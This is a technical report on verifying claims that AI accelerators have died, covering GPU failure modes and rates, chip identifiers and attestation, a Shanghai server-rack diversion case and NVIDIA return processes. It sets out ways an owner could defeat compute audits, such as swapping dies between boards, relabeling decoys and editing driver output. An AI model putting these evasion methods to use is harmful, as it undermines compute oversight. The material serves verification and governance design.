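# Chain of custody for failed, returned and destroyed AI accelerators

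## How AI accelerators fail and what a missing usage log leaves to be shown

An AI accelerator is a processor for AI computation, such as a data-center GPU (graphics processing unit) or Google's TPU (tensor processing unit). Developers train and run large AI models on thousands of these chips at once, so several proposals for regulating AI, or for verifying a treaty about it, would have auditors check what the chips do. The auditors would use usage logs, which are records kept for them of what each chip computed and when. If a log ends, the owner may state that the chip has permanently stopped working, which this report calls a claimed chip death. The claim is hard to check because the log would also end if somebody had moved a working chip to an undeclared building.

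### From die to server

The die, a thin piece of silicon, does the computing, and recent accelerators combine more than one. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) lists eight compute dies and 288 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for AMD's MI350X, and two compute dies and 180 GB for NVIDIA's B200. HBM consists of stacked memory dies, which sit next to the compute dies inside a single package. The package sits on a module or board with its own power components, and the modules plug into a server. A B200 server typically holds eight GPUs. NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 is denser, with 72 GPUs in a rack on 18 trays of four, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026).

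In everyday use "the chip" can mean any of these layers, and the difference matters when one breaks. A module can fail while the die on it remains sound. A sound module can also look dead because something between it and the rest of the server has failed. An AI server has more than 100 replaceable parts, according to *고장 난 GPU, AI가 먼저 원인 찾는다⋯구글, 서버 수리시간 18% 단축* (최, 2026), a Korean news report on Google's repair software. PCIe is the standard connection between a server's processor and its add-on devices. When two GPUs that share a PCIe switch disappear at once, Google's software treats the switch as the more likely cause.

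### Why a log stops

Today most of a usage log would come from outside the chip. Cloud providers already record chip-hours, accelerator types and power draw for billing and operations, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates these records as usable now. NVIDIA's H100 also has on-chip counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, data traffic and power. But these counters are meant for debugging and are accessible through firmware interfaces, so Ansari considers them weak evidence against an owner who wants to cheat. Ansari rates a tamper-resistant meter inside the chip as "requires R&D".

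A usage log depends on a working chip and a working connection, wherever its numbers come from. A dead chip performs no operations and does not answer the server's queries, so its log ends when it fails. But a log also ends when the power goes out, a cable breaks or the owner pulls the chip from its slot. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on training an AI model, mentions servers that crashed and became unreachable without warning. Most of them had power faults, which the provider promptly fixed. Other chips show no usage because nobody has given them any work. More than 11% of the accelerators in Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio have either failed or stand idle as spares, according to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026).

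### Transient faults, repairable faults and permanent death

A GPU that disappears from its server may still work, so an owner could wrongly declare it dead. Dell's support article on the PowerEdge XE9680, a server for NVIDIA GPUs, describes a fault in which the host loses one or more GPUs. The driver may record Xid 79, the code for a GPU that has "fallen off the bus", meaning that the server can no longer reach it over PCIe. The GPUs may reappear after someone cuts and restores the server's power, and the number of missing GPUs and their slots may change. Dell attributes such errors largely to retimers, small components that restore the signal along the PCIe link, and recommends updating their firmware first.

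The same symptom can have a worse cause. GPUs also fell off the bus on Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) links these events and uncorrectable memory errors to failing resistors on the GPU board. Both problems often led to the GPU being replaced, but a failed resistor does not by itself mean that the die has failed.

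Sorting faults by what fixes them helps when checking a claim that a chip is dead. A transient fault goes away after a restart, a reset or a power cycle. A repairable fault persists until a technician replaces or reworks a part. A chip is dead if no repair will make it compute again. The line between repairable and dead is partly economic, since an owner may give up on a board that a specialist would fix.

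Engineers who study failures usually classify them differently, because they want to know how fast a job can resume. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) contrasts "hardware-operable" failures, after which work continues on the same GPUs, with "fatal" ones, which include any that need a reset, a repair or a replacement. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026) likewise counts a failure as "device-invalidating" even if the GPU needs only a reset. A "fatal" entry in an operator's records is therefore weak evidence that a chip is dead.

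The driver's fault codes also suggest that a fault need not mean replacing the GPU. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a production B200 cluster, lists the codes that appeared there and NVIDIA's prescribed response to each. Xid 79 calls for a server reboot. Faults in NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, call for a GPU reset, and a contained memory error calls for a program restart. None of the listed responses is a replacement, although a fault that kept recurring would presumably lead to one. GPUs can also work around some faulty memory. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) explains that A100 and H100 GPUs substitute a spare row of memory for a faulty one, and that this fails only once the memory bank has run out of spares.

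Some defective chips still run. Lablup's operators repeatedly excluded certain servers because they had become slow, often without any error code. Other defective chips compute wrong answers. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta training job in which numerical errors traced to just seven servers caused 37 interruptions, some of which took days to investigate. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), heavy training can also activate latent defects that factory tests would probably miss. An operator has good reason to remove such a chip from a training run. Its log then ends, but the chip can still do a great deal of computing for someone who can tolerate slowness or errors.

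### How often chips fail

The most widely quoted failure rate is about 9% a year. It derives from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on training a language model on 16,384 H100 GPUs. Over 54 days Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, of which it attributed 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to their HBM. Scaled up to a year, this gives

(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 0.091, or 9.1%.

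(The report's table puts the share of faulty GPUs at 30.1%, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. If the percentage is right and the count wrong, the rate comes to about 8%.)

*Hardware lifecycle, warranty, and retirement for AI data centers*, a guide for lawyers and investors, mistakenly repeats the 9% as a GPU failure rate and extends it to 27% over three years. Meta counted events that stopped the training job. One GPU could stop the job several times, and a restart could fix it. The report does not give the number of GPUs that Meta replaced. Significant manual intervention was necessary only three times, but this does not show how many GPUs were replaced, because software can drop a broken server from the job and leave the repair for later. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, makes the same objection and offers replacement data instead. On the Delta cluster at NCSA, an American supercomputing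 center, operators replaced six cards in all, out of 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days.

Studies from 2026 add newer hardware and later experience:

- Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. HBM and faulty GPU compute account for 205 of the 678 interruptions in their table. On the assumption of eight GPUs per server, the calculation that gave 9.1% for Llama 3 gives about 3%. Part of the improvement came from "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs", so fewer interruptions need not mean fewer chips out of service.
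- Lablup recorded 17 failures among 504 B200s in 55 days, ten of them with a GPU fault code.
- Saereesitthipitak and colleagues followed 783 B200s and 135 RTX PRO 6000s at NVIDIA for 18 weeks. Model-serving software restarted 5,762 times. In 4,443 of these cases the GPUs were demonstrably still usable, and the other 1,319 were ambiguous. Only three further episodes, two hangs and one memory error, required a GPU reset.
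- Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DumpsterCluster*, ran 128 second-hand V100s for a year after weeding out the weak ones. Resets cured 50 of 58 incidents. The remaining eight required new parts: five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. They give a "device failure rate" of 6.25%, which counts all eight parts against 128 GPUs.

The table converts these counts into yearly rates per 100 chips.

| Source | Chips | Event counted | Per 100 chips a year |
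|---|---|---|---|
| Lablup | 504 B200 | GPU fault code | 13 |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 H100 | Job stopped by GPU or HBM fault | 9.1 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | about 32,000 GPUs | Job stopped by GPU or HBM fault | about 3 |
| Saereesitthipitak and colleagues | 918 Blackwell GPUs | Episode requiring a GPU reset | 0.9 |
| Zeoli, on Delta | 608 H100 | Card replaced | 0.82 |
| Cao and colleagues | 128 used V100 | GPU replaced | 0.8 |
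| Zeoli, on Delta | 448 A100 | Card replaced | 0.36 |

The rates for replaced GPUs are at most about a tenth of the well-known 9%, and even they may overstate permanent death, since a replaced card can be repairable. They also rest on very few events. Delta's H100 rate corresponds to two cards, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.1% and 3%. For the B200, these studies report faults and resets but no comparable replacement rate. Conditions also vary. *SIGMA* (2025) describes frequent disruptions on accelerators that are new to the field, and *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failures of 2–5% a month at IBM, many of which needed vendor repairs. IBM's figure covers hardware failures in general, so it can't be converted into a rate of dead GPUs.

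The choice of rate has practical consequences for an auditor. Take an owner with 100,000 H100s. If 9% a year is normal, 9,000 claimed deaths will raise no eyebrows. At Delta's rate the expected number is about 820, and the other 8,000 or so call for an explanation. Even a well-measured rate, though, can only show that an owner has claimed too many deaths in total. It says nothing about whether a particular chip is dead. (How many claims an auditor would need to sample is a matter for the worked reconciliation near the end.)

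### What a claimed death has to establish

An owner who gives up on a chip may return it to the vendor, have it repaired, keep it in storage, resell it or have it destroyed. These are the chip's possible dispositions, and if nobody can show which one occurred, the chip is unaccounted for. The owner's incentives differ among dispositions. Cao and colleagues found used V100s selling for about $60 and used H100s for $18,500, so a working H100 recorded as scrap is worth a lot to whoever takes it away.

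A chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held an object, where and when, connects the end of a log with a disposition. Some of the necessary record-keeping has precedents. *The Use of Variational Inference for Lifetime Data with Spatial Correlations* (2025) notes that researchers could extract the serial numbers, locations, failure types and life spans of GPUs in the Titan supercomputer from inventory runs and failure logs. A chain of custody must also cover what happens after a GPU leaves the machine, when those records stop.

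A claim that a chip has died holds up only if three things are true. The log must belong to the physical chip in question, which depends on the identifiers that the next section examines. The chip must be dead, which a blank log or an Xid code does not show. And it must have stayed dead from the day of the claim until the day somebody checks it. Evidence for one of these does little to establish the others. For example, a flawless test report on a dead module does not support the claim if the log came from a different module.

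Ansari argues that the sensible standard for hardware of this kind is tamper evidence, as in nuclear inspections, rather than absolute protection against tampering. Applied to claimed deaths, the aim would be to make a false claim likely to leave a trace. There are four false claims to look for:

- A working chip declared dead. The log really is the chip's own, but the chip computes elsewhere or waits in a storeroom. This breaks the link between the blank log and an actual failure.
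- A decoy. The owner shows an inspector an object that passes for the chip, such as an empty housing or a cheaper module, while the real chip is somewhere else. The link between log and object fails.
- Another chip's remains under this chip's number. Here the inspector sees a genuine dead accelerator of the right model, perhaps one that failed years ago, with a false label. A test for signs of life would come out just as the owner promised, which makes this claim harder to catch than a decoy.
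- A dead chip later repaired. The owner told the truth on the day of the claim. A repair shop then replaced a resistor or a memory stack, and the chip went back to work without a log. No examination at the time of failure can rule this out, unless the chip was beyond repair by then or somebody kept hold of it afterward.

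## How a usage log is tied to one physical chip

A usage log refers to a chip by an identifier, such as a serial number. To check a claim that a chip is dead, an inspector has to find that identifier on the dead hardware, or find another one that a reliable record links to it. Accelerators have several identifiers, from the label on the rack to a number inside the die. These are good enough for warranty claims and maintenance, where people seldom have a reason to lie about which chip is which, but an auditor has to allow for an owner who swaps labels and parts or edits the records.

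### Identifiers from the rack to the die

The server maker gives each rack or chassis a serial number, which appears in sales, warranty and loan records. This number identifies the box regardless of which GPUs are inside. On some platforms, nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's command-line GPU monitoring tool, also reports a GPU's chassis serial number and slot. These values describe where the GPU is installed, so they change when someone moves it. If a log identifies chips only by server and slot, it can continue without a gap after a technician replaces a GPU, and the auditor may never learn that the original chip has left.

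Each GPU board also has its own serial number. NVIDIA prints this number on every GPU, with a bar code (NVIDIA, 2023). The driver reports the same number, as do many baseboard management controllers, which are small separate computers for managing servers remotely. The electronic copy is probably in the InfoROM, a small memory on the board for configuration and state data. NVIDIA's manual for nvidia-smi calls the serial number immutable but also describes an InfoROM image "flashed on the board", so somebody with the right tools can presumably rewrite that memory. Somebody could fake the printed copy with just a new sticker.

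It can also be unclear which part a serial number belongs to. In the sample output in NVIDIA's guide, a baseboard for GPU modules and one of the modules have the same 13-digit serial number, while the entry for the module's own board has a part number but no serial number. This may be placeholder data, but an auditor who found it in a real inventory would have to ask which part had failed.

NVIDIA recommends that software identify GPUs by something other than the serial number, because several GPUs on one board may share one. Each GPU has a unique UUID (universally unique identifier) and a unique 64-bit number that NVIDIA calls the Per Device Identifier. But the UUID does not correspond to any label on the board, so UUIDs in a log identify a working GPU precisely but are hard to match to a dead module. Dell's technicians have a milder version of this problem when a customer sends only nvidia-smi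 output and they have to work out which card to replace. Dell advises them to look up the card in the server's own hardware report, which they can search by UUID or, more easily, by serial number. An auditor would need a similar list that pairs UUIDs with serial numbers, and somebody would have to compile it while the GPUs still worked.

All the electronic readings described so far pass through the owner's computers. The output of nvidia-smi is plain text that the owner can edit.

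The ECID, or electronic chip ID, is in the die itself. It typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer, according to nacicankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, a blog post on tracking AI hardware. The manufacturer writes it during wafer test, before packaging, by blowing microscopic fuses. Nobody can restore a blown fuse. An attacker could blow more of them and so corrupt the number, but changing it to a chosen value would mean opening the package and rebuilding circuitry with a focused ion beam. Laboratories can look for signs that somebody has opened and resealed a package. (nacicankaya suggests that they could also detect traces of the acids used, but found no published demonstration of this for tampering.)

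An inspector can read the ECID without opening the package by connecting to the test access port, a set of four or five electrical contacts on the circuit board. Chip companies often lock these ports to protect their secrets, so the inspector may need the vendor's help.

The last identifier is the attestation key, a secret key that a chip uses to prove its identity by signing a message. The vendor issues a certificate showing that the key belongs to a genuine device. The table compares all the identifiers on the points that matter for a dead chip. Several entries are inferences from how the identifier works.

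| Identifier | Who assigns it | Who has a list | How an owner could alter or move it | Readable on a dead chip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rack or chassis serial number | Server maker | Server maker, sometimes with a public warranty database | Change the label, or put other GPUs in the box | Yes |
| Board serial number, printed | NVIDIA | Presumably NVIDIA, plus the owner's inventory | Change the label, or put other silicon on the board | Yes, unless the label is gone |
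| Board serial number, electronic | NVIDIA | Same as for the printed number | Rewrite the board's memory, or edit the driver's output | Perhaps, if that memory survives |
| UUID and Per Device Identifier | NVIDIA | The owner's monitoring records | Edit the driver's output | No, since there is no label |
| ECID | Foundry or test firm | Probably the foundry | Very hard to alter, and stays with the die | Only if the test port still works under power |
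| Attestation key | NVIDIA or its factory | NVIDIA has the certificates | Very hard to copy, but moves with the silicon that holds it | No |

Besides identifiers, a module stores some of its own history. The nvidia-smi manual describes "blackbox" data in the InfoROM, which includes cumulative running time. It also describes memory-error counts that persist for the life of the GPU and that users cannot clear with the tool on the A100 generation and later. If a specialist could recover such data from a dead board, an auditor could compare it with the log. For example, a module with 300 recorded running hours can't be the source of a two-year usage log. The comparison would expose a careless substitution, but probably not one by an owner who could rewrite the stored data.

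### A dead chip cannot sign

Attestation is the strongest of these identifiers while a chip works. A verifier sends the chip a nonce, a random number used only once. The chip signs the nonce together with measurements of its firmware, and the verifier checks the signature against the vendor's certificate. Because each nonce is new, an owner cannot replay an earlier reply. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what a verifier receives for a GPU, including the nonce, the hardware model and a "Universal Entity Id". If the chip, or a meter with its own key, also signed each entry in the usage log, the signatures would tie the log to that key beyond reasonable doubt.

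Attestation requires a working chip. Intel's attestation service forwards GPU evidence to NVIDIA for checking. That evidence comes from the NVIDIA driver, which must run on the same server as the GPU. A GPU cannot take part if its server no longer detects it, if it is unplugged in a storeroom, or if it is running in an undeclared building. A missing signature therefore does not show whether a chip has failed or been hidden.

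A signature can, however, show that a chip reported dead still works. According to NVIDIA's privacy notice, its attestation service collects IP addresses and the identity and certificates of each GPU. If a chip that its owner declared dead in March requested attestation in June, NVIDIA would have a record of the request, though an owner hiding the chip would presumably avoid the service.

The key's location also matters. NVIDIA's documentation for its GB200 NVL switch system, which contains network switches rather than GPUs, says the key can be in a security component inside the main chip, in an external security chip, or in a trusted platform module (TPM), which is a standard security chip. The switch tray arrives with a key in its TPM, and an authority specific to the manufacturing facility certifies the device, according to NVIDIA's description of the certificates. An external security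 chip could still sign after the main chip had failed, or after being moved to another board, and the signature would show only where the security chip was. For an accelerator, an auditor would want the key inside a compute die, even though the key would then be lost with the die.

So the proof that a dead object once held a certain key has to come from an earlier record. The most reliable time to make one is during manufacture, before the chip has an owner with something to hide. For each accelerator the vendor would store the ECIDs of its dies, the certificate for its attestation key and the serial number of its board. An inspector could then work backward:

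1. Read the ECID from the remains, or the serial number if the ECID is out of reach.
2. Look up which attestation key the vendor recorded for that ECID or serial number.
3. Check that this key signed the usage log, up to the last entry before the claimed death.

NVIDIA has much of the information for such a record. It assigns the serial numbers and runs a public web service, Device Identity Services, for its attestation certificates. Neither fact shows that it stores ECIDs with the serial numbers or certificates. Without a factory record, an auditor could enroll chips when they are installed by reading each label and requesting a signature on the spot. This would bind the key to a board and its label, but it would bind the key to the die only if the auditor also read the ECID.

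The first step is the weak one because a damaged chip may not give its ECID. A chip whose memory has failed may still give it, since the test port needs only a small part of the die to work, but a die with a short circuit in its power supply may not. The manufacturer could also print the ECID on the package, so that it can be read without power. According to nacicankaya, IEEE-USA, the American arm of the engineers' institute IEEE, has pointed out that buyers can compare an ECID with the package markings using inexpensive tools. But counterfeiters have long sanded off and reprinted the markings on chips, and if the die doesn't respond, the inspector has nothing to compare them with. A laboratory could in principle open the package and examine the fuses under a microscope, but that would be slow and destructive, and hardly practical for thousands of chips.

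An ECID can also be copied, unlike a secret key, and a cheap circuit behind the test contacts could send any ECID the owner chose. An inspector who reads an ECID therefore still has to confirm that the contacts lead to a genuine die of the right model, for example with an X-ray image.

### How a replaced board breaks the link

Most people would check the board's serial number first, but it fails to identify the chip once the two are separated. Suppose an owner has two accelerators of the same model, each with one compute die. Board 1001 carries die A, which works. Board 1002 carries die B, which burned out years ago, and the records correctly list 1002 as dead.

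The owner has a specialist swap the two packages, so that die A is on board 1002 and die B is on board 1001. The owner then declares 1001 dead and hands it to an inspector. The printed label and the serial number in the board's memory are both correct, and the chip is the right model and is dead. Meanwhile, die A computes under the number 1002, for which nobody expects a log. The owner has made the third false claim in the previous section, presenting another chip's remains under this chip's number, without forging a label.

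Only an identifier that belongs to the die, such as the ECID, would expose the exchange. The remains would carry B's ECID, while the factory record for board 1001 would list A's. Die B cannot sign anything, and the driver cannot report its UUID because that requires a working GPU. If B's test port no longer responds either, the exchange could pass every check that doesn't involve opening the package.

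Honest repairs can also make it unclear which chip a log describes. If a repair shop moves a working die to a donor board, the log under the old serial number ends and a new one begins under the donor's, possibly after a long gap. An auditor who relied on serial numbers would conclude that one chip had failed and a different, dead chip had started working again. To keep the link, the repair shop would have to record which die left which board, and that record would need the same protection from tampering as the original log.

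In a simpler replacement, a technician puts a new module into an old server. This breaks the link between the log and the chip only if that link relies on the chassis, because the old module keeps its serial number and its die. For this kind of replacement, the auditor needs a dated record of the serial numbers of both the removed and the installed modules.

### Whether TSMC already holds a complete record

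TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes the dies for NVIDIA's data-center GPUs, could be a valuable source of such records because it is independent of both the chip's owner and its designer. nacicankaya argues that TSMC probably already has a "golden record" of all the AI chips it has made, because a standard for ECIDs has existed since 2013 and foundries need such identifiers to trace yields and defects.

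nacicankaya writes "most definitely" in the title and again late in the post, but "in all likelihood" in between. Either way the claim is an inference, and a good one as far as it goes. A foundry that could not trace a bad die to its wafer would struggle to improve its process. But it does not follow that TSMC has kept the data for every product or that the identifiers are ones an outsider could read from a finished accelerator. Chip designers also often send wafers to outside firms for testing. If such a firm blew the fuses, it or the designer might have the list instead.

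To turn even a perfect list of dies into a list of accelerators, someone would need records of which dies went into which package, because one package can contain several compute dies. The foundry's list would also include dies that failed their tests and never became products, so without packaging records, a fraudulent owner could claim that a missing die was factory scrap. A list from TSMC would omit AI chips made by other foundries, such as Samsung and China's SMIC.

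nacicankaya's practical proposal concerns the record's integrity. TSMC would arrange its chip IDs in a Merkle tree and publish only the top value. To build one, a computer calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint, for every entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and so on until one hash is left, the root. Any change to an entry changes the root, so TSMC could not quietly alter the list after publication. It could still prove to an inspector that a particular chip was on it, by revealing that entry and one neighboring hash per level. For about a million entries (2²⁰) this means 20 hashes. Because ECIDs follow a regular pattern and are easy to guess, TSMC would have to add a random value to each entry before hashing it, or outsiders could test their guesses against the revealed hashes.

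The proposal would be cheap, and it addresses a weakness of any private database. In support, nacicankaya cites the detention of three people in Taiwan in August 2025, some of them TSMC employees, on suspicion of stealing the company's process secrets. Investigators found that they had photographed over 1,000 confidential images on screens. The case is evidence of disloyal insiders, but changing a production database requires write access, which photographing a screen does not. A Merkle tree also cannot reveal entries that were false or missing from the start. nacicankaya considers this threat contrived, because someone would have had to plan secret chips before there was much reason to.

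When a chip is reported dead, a committed list of ECIDs would mainly help an inspector confirm that the remains contain a die made by TSMC. The list would not connect the die with a usage log unless it, or a matching list from the vendor, also included the attestation key. It also would not show who had owned the chip. nacicankaya acknowledges that it is harder to establish where the chips went, and cites a 2019 proposal by Zhang and Guin in which each company in the supply chain signs the ECID when it hands the chip on. A chip registry, discussed near the end of the report, would extend this kind of record to owners.

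### The Gigabyte rack in Shanghai

*Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) describes how reporters used a serial number to trace a server rack to its maker. Shanghai Shuoyao, a Chinese company, pledged a GB300 NVL72 rack as security for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). The rack contains 72 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, which require a US license to ship to China. Bloomberg's reporters found the rack's serial number in loan documents the company filed in November 2026. They entered it in a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, had built the rack. Gigabyte declined to name the first buyer.

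At a press conference three days later, Gigabyte said it had traced the serial numbers to shipments to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026), a Reuters report. The company did not name the customer and did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai. According to an AFP report from the same day, however, Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026), Gigabyte was still investigating whether the two racks were the same. Gigabyte also described the rack as a sample exported under the required license, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). It has not published the license.

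The trace is persuasive because it combines records from parties with different interests. The borrower gave the number to obtain a loan, while Gigabyte had its own shipping records and no obvious motive to link them to an embarrassing find in Shanghai. A made-up number would be unlikely to match a Gigabyte rack. If Reuters' account is right, the rack was shipped to Malaysia in late 2025 and appeared in a loan filing in Shanghai about a year later.

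Nobody has publicly established who moved the rack between those points, when it crossed the border or how many companies owned it on the way. Gigabyte requires its customers to promise in writing that they will not divert servers. But as TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) notes, a signed pledge does not tell the vendor where a rack ends up, and serial numbers often help only afterward. In this case the serial numbers helped because a borrower needed collateral, and an owner who paid cash might have left no such record.

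The filing is also weaker evidence than a physical inspection, because a borrower could copy a genuine serial number from a photograph and pledge a rack it did not have. Smugglers can also mislead on-site inspectors by relabeling decoy servers, a practice discussed in the section on export controls.

A rack's serial number does not identify the individual chips inside it. AsiaOne describes Bloomberg as having identified the chips "from their serial numbers", but in Stan's account the number belonged to the rack, and Voltgrid News found no report that described individual GPUs. One rack number covers 72 GPUs on 18 removable trays, so somebody could have swapped any or all of the trays between Malaysia and Shanghai without changing the number in the loan documents.

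Suppose the GPUs had been subject to usage logs and the Malaysian buyer had reported all 72 as dead. The loan filing would have made the claim look very suspicious, but the buyer could have answered that it had sold the rack for its frame, power supplies and cooling, and that any GPUs now in it came from someone else. The rack's serial number could not settle the dispute. The serial numbers of the GPU boards in Shanghai would be stronger evidence, although someone might have replaced the dies on them. A newly generated signature from one of the supposedly dead GPUs would refute the claim for that GPU.

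## What vendor return records show

If the owner of a failed chip returns it to the vendor, the vendor examines it and keeps records separate from the owner's. The return begins with an RMA (return merchandise authorization), the vendor's approval and case number for sending back a failed product. An owner may offer the RMA number as proof that a chip died, but the number shows only that the vendor agreed to take a chip back. An auditor also needs to know whether the chip arrived, whether it was the right one and whether it was dead.

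The early steps of a return are fairly well documented. NVIDIA's *RMA Process* (2023) covers data-center GPUs under an older brand name, Tesla, and its text differs little from NVIDIA's *Tesla RMA Submission Process* (2014). It is still written for a card in a PCIe slot, so some of its advice, such as checking the card's power cables, does not fit the modules in an eight-GPU server. NVIDIA last edited the return terms in its *Enterprise Support and Services User Guide* (2025) in late 2023; the March 2025 edition changed only links. These guides cover little of what happens after the customer ships the chip. The table lists the records that a return should produce; the entries from removal onward are mostly inferences.

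| Step | Record | Who makes it | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Fault log | Operator | Server and slot, perhaps UUID |
| Diagnosis | Bug report, field diagnostic log | Operator, with NVIDIA's tools | Whatever the driver can still read |
| Warranty check | Support case | Vendor | Case number, customer's contract, often the server's serial number |
| Approval | RMA | Vendor | RMA number |
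| Removal | Service report | Vendor's or operator's technician | Serial numbers of old and new part, if the technician notes them |
| Shipment | Waybill | Carrier | Tracking number |
| Receipt | Warehouse entry | Vendor or its contractor | RMA number, board serial number |
| Failure analysis | Test report | Vendor or its contractor | Board serial number, perhaps ECID |
| Repair, replacement or scrap | Stock or scrap entry | Vendor or its contractor | Board serial number, possibly a new one |

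### From the first fault to the RMA number

Suppose an H100 stops responding in a DGX, NVIDIA's brand of AI server. The operator's monitoring software records a fault code or a missing GPU. An administrator then runs nvidia-bug-report, a script that gathers the system's message logs, a list of PCIe devices and the output of nvidia-smi into one file. NVIDIA recommends running it immediately after the fault. If the script hangs, the administrator should restart the server, run it again and send both files.

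The operator then runs the field diagnostic, a program that tests the GPU's arithmetic units, its data transfers and all the memory that programs can use. A failure is good evidence of a hardware fault, but not that the fault is beyond repair. According to NVIDIA, a pass indicates that the hardware is in good condition and that the software may be at fault. An RMA can still exist for a GPU that passed this test, the only formal one it undergoes, but NVIDIA asks for data showing that the problem follows the GPU from one server to another.

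A completely dead GPU cannot run the diagnostic, so NVIDIA asks the operator to describe the failure, report any visible damage and try two swaps. The operator puts a known-good GPU in the suspect GPU's slot, and the suspect GPU in another server. If the fault moves with the GPU, the GPU is defective, and if it stays with the slot, the problem is in the server. The test is sound, but NVIDIA receives only the operator's account of it, so the evidence at this stage is weaker for completely dead GPUs than for those that can still run the diagnostic.

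The serial number can go missing for the same reason. NVIDIA's checklist for a return asks for both log files but does not mention a serial number. While the driver can still reach the GPU, the bug report should contain the number. Once the GPU has fallen off the bus, the report may list only its seven neighbors, and somebody has to copy the number from the label or an inventory. (The online request form presumably asks for it.)

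NVIDIA then checks whether the customer is entitled to support. According to NVIDIA, the entitlement identifies the account, the product and the "serial number when applicable". For a DGX, the serial number is probably the server's rather than the GPU's. Customers must notify NVIDIA when they move a supported system, which could give an auditor a location record that the owner doesn't control. NVIDIA starts an RMA only after a support engineer has confirmed the entitlement and the need for a return. The engineer will usually be working from data that the operator supplied.

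### From the server to the repair line

An outsider may first see the GPU when it leaves the server. NVIDIA's list of parts that customers can replace themselves in a DGX H100 or H200 includes fans, power supplies and memory, but not GPUs. According to NVIDIA, the mandatory support contract includes onsite replacement of parts, so a visiting engineer would normally remove the GPU. That engineer could record the serial numbers of the old and new modules. DGX customers can also buy spares and manage them on their own premises, according to NVIDIA's *Value Add Support Services*. Operators of servers from other companies may do the whole replacement themselves.

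Under an advance RMA, NVIDIA sends the replacement first, and the customer must ship the failed part within ten days of the replacement's arrival. Until then, the customer has two GPUs under one RMA number, and the RMA record looks the same whether the old GPU is broken or has been moved to another building. NVIDIA pays for shipping both ways if the customer uses an approved carrier, so there should also be a waybill, though it shows only that a box was shipped and not which GPU was in it.

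The most detailed public account of what happens next is weak. *Reverse Supply Chains in Semiconductor / IC Industry* (2026), an unsigned research brief, relies mainly on an interview with an NVIDIA support employee who had been in the job for eight weeks. Some of its numbers are unreliable. For example, its figure for NVIDIA's warranty reserve in January 2025 is more than six times the one in NVIDIA's accounts. Its description of daily work is plausible, though, and useful given the lack of a better source.

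According to the brief, failed parts usually go back through the company that assembled the server, such as Quanta, where they may wait two to five days for a carrier. Two contract manufacturers, Wistron and Foxconn, run the repair lines in Asia and Mexico, and another line is due to open in Dallas in July 2026. NVIDIA's staff track returns with "email and spreadsheets". Separate systems handle support tickets, materials and spare parts, and employees transfer information between them by hand. If this is accurate, NVIDIA may have a support case, a warehouse entry and a repair report for the same GPU but be unable to connect them quickly.

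The employee also described replacements that sit idle at large customers for weeks or months. NVIDIA sometimes learns that modules with certain serial numbers have a defect, and ships replacements before the old modules fail. The customer's data-center staff then need permission to swap the modules from the team whose work runs on the servers, and that team may prefer to wait for a failure. An open RMA can therefore refer to a GPU that is still running normally.

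NVIDIA aims to reproduce the fault in a returned GPU and find its root cause. The brief suggests that practice varies because the contract manufacturer, which follows NVIDIA's instructions for diagnosis and repair, can start repairs immediately if the serial number points to a known defect. Some returned GPUs may therefore have no individual failure report. Repaired modules become spares for other customers, so even a module with a confirmed failure may return to use. Failed HBM often can't be repaired, because the manufacturer bonds it into the same package as the compute dies. The best evidence that a chip has permanently failed is a scrap entry with the module's serial number and a test result from before anyone took the module apart.

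### Server makers and resellers in between

NVIDIA handles a DGX return more or less directly, but many of its GPUs reach their operators through other companies. In its filing for the quarter that ended on 26 April 2026, NVIDIA distinguishes direct customers, such as server makers, distributors and some cloud companies, from indirect customers, who buy from direct customers. NVIDIA may therefore know which server maker bought a GPU without knowing who runs it.

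Exxact's *RMA Workflow* summarizes 2,748 return tickets from the company, which builds servers and workstations from other companies' parts. Staff repeatedly had to ask customers for the serial number, addresses and warranty status before a return could proceed. Many successful cases then depended on ASUS, Supermicro or another manufacturer. A failed GPU in such a server could have a ticket at Exxact, an RMA number at Supermicro and another at NVIDIA.

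A GPU's own serial number can drop out at several points along this route:

- The customer returns a whole server, and the paperwork carries only the server's serial number. Exxact advises its staff to decide early whether they need a component or the full system, because many tickets stalled when this was unclear.
- The server maker identifies the part by its own numbering. Dell, for example, uses a "piece part identification" for components.
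- The reseller replaces the GPU from its own stock and sends the failed one onward later, perhaps on a pallet with many others.
- The repairer moves the package to another board, as the previous section described.

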